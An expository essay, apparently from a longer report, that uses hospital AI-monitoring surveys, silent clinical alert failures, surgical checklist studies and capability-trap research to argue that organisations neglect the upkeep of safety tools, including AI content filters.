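The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their information technology every year, and asks each chief executive to pass the questions to whoever knows most about it. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI connected to their electronic health records in 2024. The table shows how many of those hospitals had checked their models with their own data.

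| Check | All or most models | Some or few models | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71% | 11% | 15% |
| Bias | 57% | 17% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 58% | 20% | 18% |

Very few hospitals said they had done no checks of a particular type. The share was 3% to 5% if the total includes "don't know" answers, as the survey's notes suggest. It is more worrying that in nearly one in five hospitals, the person who was supposed to know most about its technology could not say whether anyone checked the models after launch.

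About 41% of all hospitals used predictive AI and monitored most or all of their models, while about 30% used it but did not report monitoring that many. Some of that 30% monitored a few models, possibly the ones most likely to cause harm.

Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that had tested all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that had done so for bias rose from 44% to 57%. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, found nearly identical rates, as expected, because they analyzed the same survey.

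Some widely reported figures make hospitals look less careful than they are. Healthcare Dive covered a Health Affairs analysis of the 2023 survey and reported that fewer than half of hospitals (44%) evaluated their models for bias. That matches the share that Chang and colleagues give for hospitals that had checked all or most of their models. Including hospitals that had checked only some or a few raises the share to 73%.

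The survey probably overstates how much upkeep hospitals do. It has no question about how often they repeat a check, so a hospital that tested its models once in 2022 could truthfully say that it had evaluated them. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and Huang and colleagues found that the others tended to be smaller and more rural, and were less likely to belong to a larger health system. Both teams adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for hospitals that ignored the survey because nobody there kept track of their AI.

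The rates varied widely by type of hospital. The figures below appear to use the stricter measure, the share of hospitals that had checked all or most of their models by 2024.

| Hospital type | Accuracy | Bias | After launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multihospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 or more beds | 74% | 61% | 65% |
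| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Nonprofit | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |

The gap between independent hospitals and members of larger systems is the widest among these pairs, and it grew between 2023 and 2024. The share checking accuracy rose from 66% to 76% among system members but fell from 44% to 41% among independents. A system can spread the cost of a data scientist over many hospitals, while an independent hospital has to pay the whole salary. This could explain the gap, although the survey did not ask hospitals for their reasons.

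The high rates at for-profit hospitals are harder to interpret. Only 222 of them took part in the 2024 survey, and many probably belonged to a few large chains. If a chain's head office requires all its hospitals to check their models, dozens of hospitals may give the same answer because of one decision.

Money probably matters too. The Health Affairs analysis found more local checking at hospitals with high operating margins and those that had developed their own models. Hospitals that build models already employ people who can test them, but hospitals that buy models may not.

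### Accountability on paper

Naming someone responsible for a model is much easier than checking the model. In the 2024 survey, 97% of hospitals using predictive AI named at least one person or group accountable for evaluating it, but only 58% reported monitoring all or most of their models after launch. So at least 39% had someone accountable but did not report monitoring most of their models.

More than half of hospitals named three or more accountable parties. About 66% had a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% named department leaders and 41% named information technology staff. Several groups may catch problems that one would miss, but they may also leave the work to each other, as developers and deployers can. Chang and colleagues did not report whether hospitals with more accountable parties checked more of their models.

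A smaller survey shows a similar gap between evaluating AI and having somewhere to test it. The Center for Connected Medicine and KLAS Research questioned 25 health system executives, and Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reports that 92%, or 23, said their organizations evaluated outside vendors' AI tools before using them. Only 11 of the 25 had a data platform or other environment for this, so at least 12 organizations were evaluating tools without one. Some ran limited pilots or compared the AI's work with a person's, which can be useful. But some executives said validation was difficult when the AI was built into a vendor's platform or when they couldn't test it on their own data.

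In a 2025 Healthcare Financial Management Association survey of financial executives, 70% of health systems had some process for governing AI and 18% had a mature program, according to Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. Even among those with mature programs, only half said they had enough resources to implement AI tools. The question was about implementation, so the answers don't show whether they had enough for upkeep.

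These checking rates cover only predictive models, but hospitals now have generative AI to maintain too. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. By 2025, 32% had a chatbot for patients. A hospital that knows how to test a sepsis score against patients' later diagnoses may have no comparable way to tell whether a chatbot's filter is missing dangerous advice.

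Outside inspection could help show whether organizations follow their own policies. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI, according to HIT Consultant (2026). Inspectors would learn more about upkeep from dated test results than from a list of committee members.

### Alerts that stopped without anyone noticing

Older hospital software shows what can happen when nobody checks it. In *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016) investigated four faults in software that reminded doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston to order tests or prescribe drugs. The software used written rules rather than machine learning.

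The researchers estimated how many alerts each rule should have produced by extending its normal pattern through the period of the fault.

| Fault | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test reminder missed new patients | More than three years | 9,774 alerts missing |
| Lead test reminder for two-year-olds stopped | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| Software upgrade set off false reminders | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
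| Heart drug reminder ignored existing prescriptions | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

The two faults that produced extra alerts lasted days or weeks, because doctors complained almost immediately. A doctor who sees a reminder to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy knows that something is wrong. The two faults that suppressed alerts lasted years, because doctors had no reason to suspect that a reminder was missing.

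The thyroid reminder covered patients who had taken the heart drug amiodarone for at least a year, because the drug can damage the thyroid. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder, which still checked for code 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code in their records, so the reminder still worked for them. New patients would not have triggered it during their first year, so the fault had no visible effect for a year. The number of alerts then fell slowly as new patients replaced old ones.

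A careless test could have missed this fault. The reminder would have worked on the record of a patient who started the drug in 2008, and only a recent patient's record would have revealed the problem. Fixed test sets for AI filters can miss new faults in the same way.

The lead reminder failed because someone, apparently by mistake, added conditions on the child's sex and smoking status to its rule. Neither condition specified which values to look for, so no child ever met them. Reminders for children aged one, three and four kept working. The reminder mattered because Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children.

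Hospital policy required staff to record every change to a rule and the reason for it, which should have made this fault easy to trace. But the record showed no changes to the lead reminder since 2006. An automatic log was also faulty and could not supply the dates, so the researchers had to restore old backup tapes to find out what had happened. Someone eventually removed the extra conditions, also without recording it. Some companies in the Sinch survey also had trouble diagnosing what had gone wrong, a problem involved in 16% of rollbacks.

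### How people found the faults

One of the researchers discovered the thyroid fault by chance in February 2013, while demonstrating the software. The team then plotted the daily number of alerts from all 201 active rules and immediately saw the gap in the lead reminder. Many users had known about faults that produced false alerts, but the hospital's safety leaders and software developers were mostly unaware of them.

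Wright and colleagues surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software, to see whether other hospitals had similar problems. All but two had experienced such malfunctions, 19 of them at least once a year. Users had reported malfunctions to 24 of the 29, while only nine had found any through ongoing testing. The respondents were volunteers from a professional mailing list, so these results do not give a national rate.

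The problem also occurred elsewhere. In *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), Wright, Ai and colleagues gathered 68 cases from 14 American sites, most of which used commercial software. User reports were again the most common way of finding faults, partly because most of the cases came from interviews and surveys about faults that staff already knew of. Silent faults were therefore probably more common than the collection suggests.

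The most common causes were mistakes in designing or building a rule, so many of the alerts had probably never worked properly. Others failed later because of a routine change elsewhere. One hospital added a new brand of the epilepsy drug carbamazepine to its list of medicines but not to the rule that reminded doctors to check patients' blood levels. The reminder then appeared only for patients on other brands.

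Malfunctions in clinical decision support are rare for any single rule but add up across a hospital. Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, in *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*, examined 226 rules over five years and found 21 suspicious changes in a combined 8,300 months of activity. At that rate, a hospital with 201 rules would have about six suspicious changes to investigate each year, though some would turn out to be harmless.

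Close monitoring doesn't prevent every fault. *Applying an Empirical Taxonomy to Alert Malfunctions in a Pragmatic Trial* (2025) describes eight malfunctions in a single blood pressure alert that researchers were monitoring as part of a clinical trial. The researchers traced the causes mainly through doctors' comments and patients' records.

An alert can also start misfiring while its software stays the same. Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had an alert that warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. Staff began dismissing it far more often in April 2023, around the time Mayo stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues took the problem to a panel of more than 30 experts who oversaw the hospital's alerts, but the panel was unfamiliar with this one (*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and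 Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, 2025). Technical staff found no error in its logic. The change in masking policy had contributed to the problem, and the people who knew about the policy didn't maintain the alert.

Graphs of daily alert counts are a cheap way to catch sudden failures like the lead reminder's, though they would have been less useful for catching the thyroid reminder's slow decline. If an employee paid $60 an hour had spent eight hours a month inspecting graphs of all 201 rules, the work would have cost $480 a month, or $57,600 over ten years. If the inspections had caught only the lead fault in that time, and within a month, they would have restored about 170,000 alerts at 34 cents each.

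The hospital should therefore have paid for the inspections if a missing lead alert did more than 34 cents of harm on average. That seems likely but isn't certain, because the same child could trigger many alerts and doctors may have ordered the legally required test without a reminder. Wright and colleagues did not measure how many children missed a test.

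## Why adjustment stops soon after installation

The thyroid reminder in Boston failed because a drug's code changed and nobody adjusted the reminder. Research on factories, offices and operating rooms suggests that such neglect is common. Organizations often adjust a new tool intensively for a few months and then treat it as finished, even if problems remain. Economists have found that much of the cost of a new technology comes after the purchase and barely appears in company accounts. None of these studies involved AI safeguards, so their findings apply by analogy.

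### The work that follows a purchase

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow remarked that one "can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Productivity growth had slowed even as computers spread, which economists call the productivity paradox.

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) explains the slow productivity gains from new technology as a delay combined with a measurement error. A firm gets little from computers until it has trained its staff, redesigned its work and fixed its software. This preparation is an intangible investment, meaning it has lasting value but doesn't appear on a balance sheet. Similarly, factories took a generation to work out layouts that made full use of electricity.

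Suppose the household-goods shop has 20 customer-service employees who each answer 100 messages a day. It installs a chatbot, and four of the employees spend the first year correcting order records, rewriting the returns rules and collecting test questions.

| | Before | First year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees answering messages | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Messages answered a day, including by the chatbot | 2,000 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
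| Messages per employee, counting all 20 | 100 | 80 | 130 |

Measured productivity falls by 20% in the first year, although the team works as hard as before and produces something valuable that the shop's figures leave out. By the third year, measured productivity is 30% higher than at the start, partly because of the earlier preparation.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues apply this reasoning to whole economies. They use total factor productivity, which is the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain. Their equation for the error in its measured growth rate simplifies to:

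error = η(g − i) + (1 − η)su

Here η is intangible investment as a share of all output, g is measured productivity growth and i is the growth of intangible investment. The stock of intangible assets grows at rate u and earns a return equal to a share s of measured output. The η(g − i) term is negative when intangible investment grows faster than measured productivity, because official figures don't count that investment as output. The other term is positive when the stock is growing, because official figures attribute the output of intangible assets to productivity.

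Suppose intangible investment is 5% of output and growing by 40% a year, while measured productivity grows by 1%. The hidden assets also grow by 40%, but because they are new, they earn only 1% of measured output. Measured productivity growth is then 1.6 percentage points too low, and true growth is 2.6%. Years later, intangible investment is still 5% of output but grows by only 3% a year. Measured productivity grows by 2%, and the hidden assets now earn 8% of output and grow by 10%. Measured growth is now 0.7 points too high, and true growth is 1.3%. The measurement error dips and then rises, which gives the J-curve its name.

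Brynjolfsson and colleagues used share prices to estimate the hidden investment. When a firm's market value rose by more than its measured investment, they treated the difference as intangible investment. They estimated that American productivity was 11.3% above the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, which implies that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. In the journal version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) attribute the 15.9% to intangibles related to computer hardware and software.

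The estimate depends heavily on what share prices measure. The model assumes perfect competition, but a firm's market value can also rise because it has gained power over its customers or because investors are too optimistic. The 15.9% could therefore be well off, although the argument that preparation is expensive and poorly measured doesn't depend on the exact figure. Applying the same method to AI showed small but growing effects. The data ended before companies began using chatbots built on large language models, so this result is weak evidence about current AI products.

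A safeguard needs similar preparation. The shop has to label examples of its own traffic, teach reviewers about its products and record the reason for each exception to a rule. This work takes staff time, and its benefits are even harder to see than the chatbot's. A good filter reduces fraud and injuries to customers, but it doesn't increase the number of messages answered. A manager who judged it by messages per employee would see the dip in the first year but never the recovery.

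### Bought, put to use and still working

Sales figures can hide a lack of preparation. Fichman and Kemerer (1999), in *The illusory diffusion of innovation*, introduced the term "assimilation gap" for the difference between how many organizations have acquired a technology and how many have put it to real use. They measure the gap by comparing two cumulative curves, one for organizations that have acquired the technology and one for those that have deployed it. They also developed tests for whether a gap is large enough to matter and whether two technologies' gaps really differ.

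They applied these methods to three technologies for software developers:

- relational databases, which store information in linked tables
- fourth-generation languages, which let programmers do common jobs with less code
- computer-aided software engineering (CASE) tools, which help developers design and build other software

All three had significant gaps, but the gap for CASE tools was much larger. A company that relied on sales figures could have concluded that CASE tools were about to become standard, even though many buyers were hardly using them.

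Fichman and Kemerer argue that two characteristics of a technology make a large gap between purchases and deployment more likely. One is increasing returns to adoption, which means that the technology becomes more useful as more organizations adopt it, so firms may buy early if they expect everyone else to follow. The other is a knowledge barrier, which means that the technology is hard to learn to use well. Together, these characteristics can lead many firms to buy a technology but few to deploy it. The gaps they found were largely the sizes they expected. CASE tools probably had an especially high knowledge barrier because a team had to change how it designed software, not just learn a new program. Organizations that adopted them got varied results, which Orlikowski (1991) tried to explain in *Radical and Incremental Innovations in Systems Development*.

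To choose a threshold for an AI safeguard, a deployer needs labeled traffic and some knowledge of statistics. It may buy a filter before it can use one well, for example because customers or insurers ask whether it has one.

To measure the gap for safeguards, researchers would need to define effective use. They might count a filter as effectively used if every product sends its messages through it, someone has tested it on new attacks in the past six months, and someone reads its flags. The invented figures below apply this definition to 100 deployers.

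| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have bought a filter | 20 | 50 | 80 | 95 |
| Have ever used it effectively | 8 | 25 | 45 | 60 |
| Use it effectively now | 8 | 22 | 34 | 38 |

In year 4, a vendor would count 95 customers, but the assimilation gap is 35 deployers that have never used their filters effectively. Fichman and Kemerer's curves are cumulative, so this gap leaves out another 22 deployers that once used their filters effectively but no longer do. Including them brings the shortfall to 57. The difference matters because the 35 need help getting started, while the 22 need to resume their upkeep.

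No survey has published these figures for AI safeguards. The closest available evidence comes from American hospitals. Far more of them have named someone accountable for their predictive AI than report monitoring most of their models after launch, so counting named officials would be about as misleading a measure of monitoring as counting purchases.

### A few months of attention

Even an organization that actually uses a tool may soon stop improving it. *Windows of Opportunity* (Tyre and Orlikowski, 1994), a study of three manufacturing and service organizations, found that users adapted new technology much less evenly than many researchers had assumed. Those researchers expected users to learn about a technology gradually and keep refining it.

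Installing a tool set off a burst of changes, often a short one, as people explored it and dealt with unexpected problems. In *Exploiting Opportunities for Technological Improvement in Organizations*, an article for managers, Tyre and Orlikowski write that effort and attention fell dramatically after the first few months. Users went back to their regular work and built the tool into their standard procedures, along with any problems they had not solved. Later changes came in spurts, when something unexpected happened or users discovered a new way to use the tool.

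The same thing could happen to the shop's filter. Suppose reviewers notice in its second week that it flags every message containing the word "bleach". An engineer promises to fix the rule, and in the meantime the reviewers dismiss those flags without reading the messages. Then the launch project ends and the engineer moves to other work. A year later, new reviewers learn to dismiss bleach flags as part of their training. Nobody thinks of the rule as faulty any more, and a customer who writes that she has mixed bleach with drain cleaner gets no help.

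The burst of adjustment is also too short to reveal many of the problems that matter most. When problems occur at random times, rarer ones are less likely to appear in the first three months.

| Average frequency of the problem | Chance that it appears in the first three months |
|---|---|
| Once a month | 95% |
| Once every six months | 39% |
| Once a year | 22% |
| Once every five years | 5% |

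Staff who adjust a filter for three months will therefore deal with most of the frequent nuisances and few of the rare disasters. They also can't fix problems that don't exist yet, such as an attack that somebody invents in the sixth month. If the shop installs its filter in January, the first Christmas rush will come long after the adjustments have stopped.

Waiting for a surprise is a particularly poor way to maintain a safeguard, because failures like the missing reminders in Boston can go unnoticed for years. Work on the safeguard may then resume only after a serious injury or a lawsuit.

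The maintainers of the intrusion detection rules that Dhananjeyan and Kumaran examined withdrew few exclusions after the first year, which is consistent with a short burst of adjustment. But Tyre and Orlikowski studied only three organizations, more than 30 years ago, and few of the tools in such workplaces would have faced an opponent who changed tactics. Attackers might surprise a safeguard's staff more often and so give them more reasons to resume adjusting it, as long as the staff notice the attacks.

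The burst of adjustment doesn't have to end. Orlikowski later studied a firm where people kept changing how they worked with a new system, often in unplanned ways. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Improvising organizational transformation over time*, she thought that the particular changes depended on the firm but that the process of continual adaptation was probably general. Together, the two studies suggest that a short burst is common but not inevitable. Pressure from other work could be one reason it ends, as in the capability trap, where urgent tasks take time away from improvement.

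### A checklist in eight hospitals

Surgery is a test case for what happens when a promising safety tool spreads from a few committed organizations to everyone. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud at three points: before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity, checks that antibiotics have been given in time and counts the sponges.

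*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 after, at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of complications, including death, fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

The hospitals had a lot of help. Each had a local leader, support from its administrators and a full-time employee to collect data. The researchers told each leader where the hospital was falling short, supplied a training video, held a conference call with the local team and visited in person. They began collecting the second set of data in the first week of using the checklist and aimed to finish within three months, though three hospitals needed up to three more. They therefore measured the checklist's effects when Tyre and Orlikowski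 would expect it to get the most attention. Haynes and colleagues recognized that they had not shown how long the gains would last.

Results from individual hospitals make it hard to say why patients did better. The researchers tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, staff already completed all six for 94% of patients, and that share did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%, although no patient received all six steps before or after. However, the share of its patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical site infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%.

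Better use of antibiotics probably explains much of the improvement at the second of these hospitals but can't explain the improvement at the first. Staff there may have communicated better, or may have worked more carefully because they knew researchers were studying them. Haynes and colleagues could not rule out the second possibility, known as the Hawthorne effect, but they found that having an observer in the operating room made no difference to the overall result.

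The evidence on deaths was also weaker in high-income countries. At the four hospitals there, the death rate fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. At the other four, it fell from 2.1% to 1.0%.

### The same checklist across Ontario

In July 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to publicly report their use of surgical safety checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared about 109,000 operations at 101 hospitals before each hospital introduced the checklist with 106,000 operations three to six months afterwards.

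| | Eight hospitals, before | Eight hospitals, after | Ontario, before | Ontario, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% | 7.0% | 3.86% | 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the checklist had no effect. The margin of error for the change in the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. That rules out a reduction close to the halving in the original study, but is consistent with a smaller benefit. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in the later period.

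Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in 92% of operations in the spring of 2010 and in at least 98% from then on. Some observers doubted such figures, as the title of The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* shows. Nearly all the hospitals had run some kind of educational program, but the province had not required formal training for surgical teams. Urbach and colleagues point out that a Dutch hospital with a mandatory checklist fully completed it in only 39% of operations.

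Suppose the checklist reduces deaths by a third when a team really uses it, roughly the change at the original study's high-income hospitals. If Ontario's teams really used it in 39% of operations, deaths would have fallen by 13%. The actual fall was about 8%, and 13% is well within the margin of error. Ontario's result is therefore consistent with a useful tool that many teams used only on paper, but also with a tool that does not prevent deaths.

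### Why the results differed

*Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019) presents both sides of the dispute. Urbach and Dimick find it implausible that a short checklist could halve deaths, since modern hospitals already required most of its steps. They argue that the studies with the most impressive results often selected hospitals or patients that would have done well anyway.

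After the Dutch hospital introduced the checklist, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed it, but were 57% higher than before among patients whose teams did not use it at all. Skipping a checklist shouldn't make surgery more dangerous than it was when nobody had one, so teams probably skipped it for the patients in the greatest danger. That would make the checklist look far more effective than it was.

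Haynes and Gawande, who worked on the original study, reply that hospitals need help to use the checklist properly. They cite England, where the checklist was mandated early without such help, and hospitals did the paperwork very well but used the checklist inconsistently. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a program of coaching and team training reduced deaths after inpatient surgery by 22%, with no such change at other hospitals in the state. Urbach and Dimick respond that there was no effect across the state as a whole, and that hospitals that complete a demanding program differ from those that don't.

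Scotland avoids this problem because its program covered the whole country. Haynes and Gawande put the fall in surgical deaths there at 39%, while *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* gives 36.6%. Patients who did not have surgery saw no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general probably doesn't explain the fall. But the checklist was one part of a larger safety program, and the other parts may account for much of the effect.

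In Scotland, surgical death rates fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the program, 0.069 while hospitals were introducing it, and 0.019 afterwards. Improvement was fastest during the introduction, as Tyre and Orlikowski's work would predict. But death rates kept falling after that, though more slowly, so a burst of attention can leave lasting gains.

The dispute is partly about whether the training and support that come with the checklist count as part of it. Haynes and Gawande accept that the checklist's effect may be inseparable from them. Urbach and Dimick agree that the checklist improves teamwork and that hospitals should keep using it. On balance, the evidence supports a modest benefit that depends on how teams use the checklist. It gives little reason to expect that requiring every hospital to adopt one will reproduce the results from the first eight hospitals.

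A similar mandate for AI safeguards could fail the same way. If a regulator required every deployer to have a filter and report its own compliance, nearly all might truthfully report that they had one. Those reports would not show whether anyone had tuned the filter's threshold or read the queue.

### Checklist use after the training ended

Almost 90% of operating rooms in highly developed countries had adopted the surgical safety checklist by 2019, according to *Checking in on the Checklist* (Buissonniere, 2019). It spread less easily elsewhere. *Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation in a Tunisian University Hospital* (Aouicha, Tlili and colleagues, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization attempted national introductions in 15 African countries in 2011, and that only one hospital had succeeded a year later.

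Aouicha and colleagues also measured how often a hospital that did adopt the checklist used it. Staff received training and support for 15 months, and the researchers then followed up for four more. They looked for the form in 40 randomly chosen patient records from each month, rather than asking the hospital how often it used the checklist.

| Operations | Share with a checklist in the record |
|---|---|
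| During the 15 months of support | 42.5% |
| During the four months of follow-up | 29.4% |
| Planned | 48.1% |
| Emergency | 10.1% |
| Day shift | 47.0% |
| Night shift | 9.0% |

The drop from 42.5% to 29.4% is unlikely to be due to chance. The end of support may not fully explain it, because use had already peaked at 60% after only eight months. That peak is imprecise because it represents only 24 records in a month's sample. The figures come from one hospital and measure whether staff filed a form, not whether they performed the checks carefully.

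Staff used the checklist least in emergencies and at night, which is also worrying because a tired or hurried team may be most likely to forget something then. Nurses said time pressure and a lack of accountability got in the way.

An AI filter has an advantage over a checklist because it scores every message it receives without anyone having to remember to use it. The human parts of a safeguard are more like a checklist. Reviewers can dismiss flags unread when the queue is long, and engineers can skip a retest when a product launch is late. A deployer that checked only whether its filter was running would not notice either problem.

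### Late benefits and lost benefits

The productivity paradox is an imperfect guide to safeguards because it concerns benefits that arrive late, whereas many neglected safeguards work at first and then get worse. The unretrained filter in the JailbreaksOverTime study, for example, was effective without long preparation but became less effective over time.

A manager who confuses these situations may make the wrong decision. Waiting can be right for a new technology if staff are still training, testing and redesigning their work, but not for a filter that is falling behind attackers. Even on the J-curve, the later gains come from the earlier investment, not from time alone.

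Repeated tests on fresh attacks can distinguish the two. The table gives invented miss rates for three filters.

| | At launch | After 3 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that improves with continued tuning | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Filter tuned for three months, then left alone | 30% | 12% | 20% |
| Filter that worked well at launch, then left alone | 5% | 7% | 12% |

The filter with three months of tuning is the easiest to misjudge. At twelve months, its miss rate is a third lower than at launch but two thirds higher than when the tuning stopped. A manager who compared the twelve-month result only with the launch would report an improvement and overlook the later decline. The deployer should therefore compare each result with the filter's best result as well as its performance on the first day.

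## Why preventive work loses to urgent work

Staff who stop adjusting a safeguard soon after installing it usually have more urgent work, such as a feature that a customer is waiting for. This explains why they put off upkeep that nobody is waiting for, but not why they fail to return to it later. Research on factories, pay and accidents suggests several reasons, which call for different remedies. Most of this research did not involve AI, so its findings apply to safeguards by analogy.

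### The capability trap

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) describes a cycle called the capability trap. Capability here means how much useful output an hour of work produces. It falls unless someone maintains it, because machines wear out and procedures become outdated.

When output falls short of its target, an organization can close the gap in three ways:

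- Staff can work harder, which raises output immediately but only for as long as the extra effort lasts.
- They can improve the process, which raises the output of every later hour but takes months or years.
- They can take shortcuts, moving time from maintenance, training or documentation to output.

Each response forms a feedback loop, because the gap prompts an action that narrows it. A fourth loop, reinvestment, strengthens whichever course the organization has chosen. If improvement raises capability, staff meet their targets in less time and can use the time saved for further improvement. If shortcuts lower capability, staff need more hours to meet the same targets and have to take even more time from maintenance.

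The trap depends on a delay, because output rises as soon as staff skip maintenance but capability declines slowly. Repenning and Sterman call this delay a "grace period", in which a supervisor gets more output and lower maintenance costs with no visible penalty.

### A 40-hour week

Suppose an employee works 40 hours a week, 32 on output and 8 on upkeep, and produces one unit an hour. Dropping upkeep raises weekly output from 32 units to 40. Capability then falls by 5% a month.

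| Months without upkeep | Weekly output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 38.0 |
| 2 | 36.1 |
| 3 | 34.3 |
| 4 | 32.6 |
| 5 | 31.0 |
| 12 | 21.6 |

Weekly output falls below its original level during the fifth month, but the early gains keep total output ahead for about nine months. Compared with regular upkeep, the employee produces about 8% more over the first six months but about 7% less over the full year. A manager whose bonus depended on half-year results would have benefited from dropping upkeep.

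Recovering from neglected upkeep lowers output before raising it. Suppose eight hours of upkeep a week keep capability steady and 16 hours raise it by 5% a month. If the employee switches to 16 hours after a year of neglect, weekly output drops at once from 21.6 units to 13. Weekly output takes about five months to overtake what it would have been under continued neglect, and capability takes more than a year to recover fully. A manager who expected quick results might cancel the extra upkeep in its second month.

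Few managers would cancel all upkeep at once, but a slightly higher target can have the same effect. Suppose the target rises from 32 units to 34 and the employee takes the extra time from upkeep. Each hour of upkeep lost reduces capability by a further 0.625% a month, the rate implied by the first example.

| Months after the target rises | Hours on output | Hours on upkeep | Weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|
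| 0 | 34.0 | 6.0 | 34.0 |
| 2 | 35.0 | 5.0 | 34.0 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 3.6 | 34.0 |
| 6 | 38.8 | 1.2 | 34.0 |
| 7 | 40.0 | 0 | 33.5 |

A manager who watches only output sees the employee meet the target exactly for six months. By the seventh month, upkeep has stopped, although nobody decided to stop it, and capability has fallen by 16%.

### Why managers blame their staff

Managers could avoid the trap by protecting time for upkeep, but four habits of thought discourage this, according to *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002). Defective products are easier to notice than the fault that caused them. Overtime brings results sooner than prevention does, and the results are more certain. Managers also want to recover the money already spent on defective products, so they favor repairing those over preventing new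 defects.

Managers may also misunderstand why pressure works. Suppose a team needs six more productive hours per person each week, and its manager, who thinks the staff are lazy, pressures them to work harder. Each employee finds two hours by taking shorter breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees output rise, credits all six hours to harder work, and so overestimates the pressure's effect on effort by a factor of three.

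When capability later declines, the manager is likely to think the staff have started slacking again. Employees may hide their shortcuts, and a manager who discovers the shortcuts will trust the staff even less. The company also promotes people who rescue late projects. An engineer at a car company told researchers that "nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened".

### The companies behind the model

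Repenning and Sterman developed the model from two improvement programs led by the same executive at an American carmaker's electronics division. They conducted 64 interviews with 56 people. In the factories, the average time to make a product fell from about 15 days to less than one day between 1988 and 1995. This freed so much floor space that the division no longer needed two of five planned factories.

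The other program was supposed to speed up product development. Engineers had to learn new software and document their designs in a shared library, but their deadlines stayed the same. Managers blamed the poor results on a lack of discipline, while engineers said they never had enough time. None of the engineers interviewed thought the program had materially changed their work.

The comparison rules out a difference in the executive as the explanation, but factories and design teams differ in many other ways. The researchers also chose the two programs because one had succeeded dramatically and the other had failed. Morrison (2007), in *Insights from Modeling the Dynamics of Process Improvement*, notes that the 2002 study included a diagram of causes but no simulation. The study therefore supports the model as a plausible explanation but does not show how common the trap is.

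In 1991, the chemical company DuPont found that it spent 10% to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants' uptime was 10% to 15% lower. A team of employees created a game in which colleagues ran a simulated plant and saw planned maintenance raise costs before reducing them. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that had adopted the program by the end of 1993, while they rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that had not. Better-run plants may have been more likely to join, which could account for some of the difference.

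BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, later used the same game. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the average time between pump failures eventually increased from 12 months to 58. One team spent $5,000 and two weeks to stop the refinery from burning excess butane, which its members had known how to do for eight years. The change saved $1.5 million a year.

Lima's results depended partly on managers who had played the game and expected costs to rise before they fell. But even a successful program can lose its staff. DuPont's program was saving an estimated $350 million a year in maintenance costs when companywide cost cuts limited its expansion.

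### A team that ships features and maintains filters

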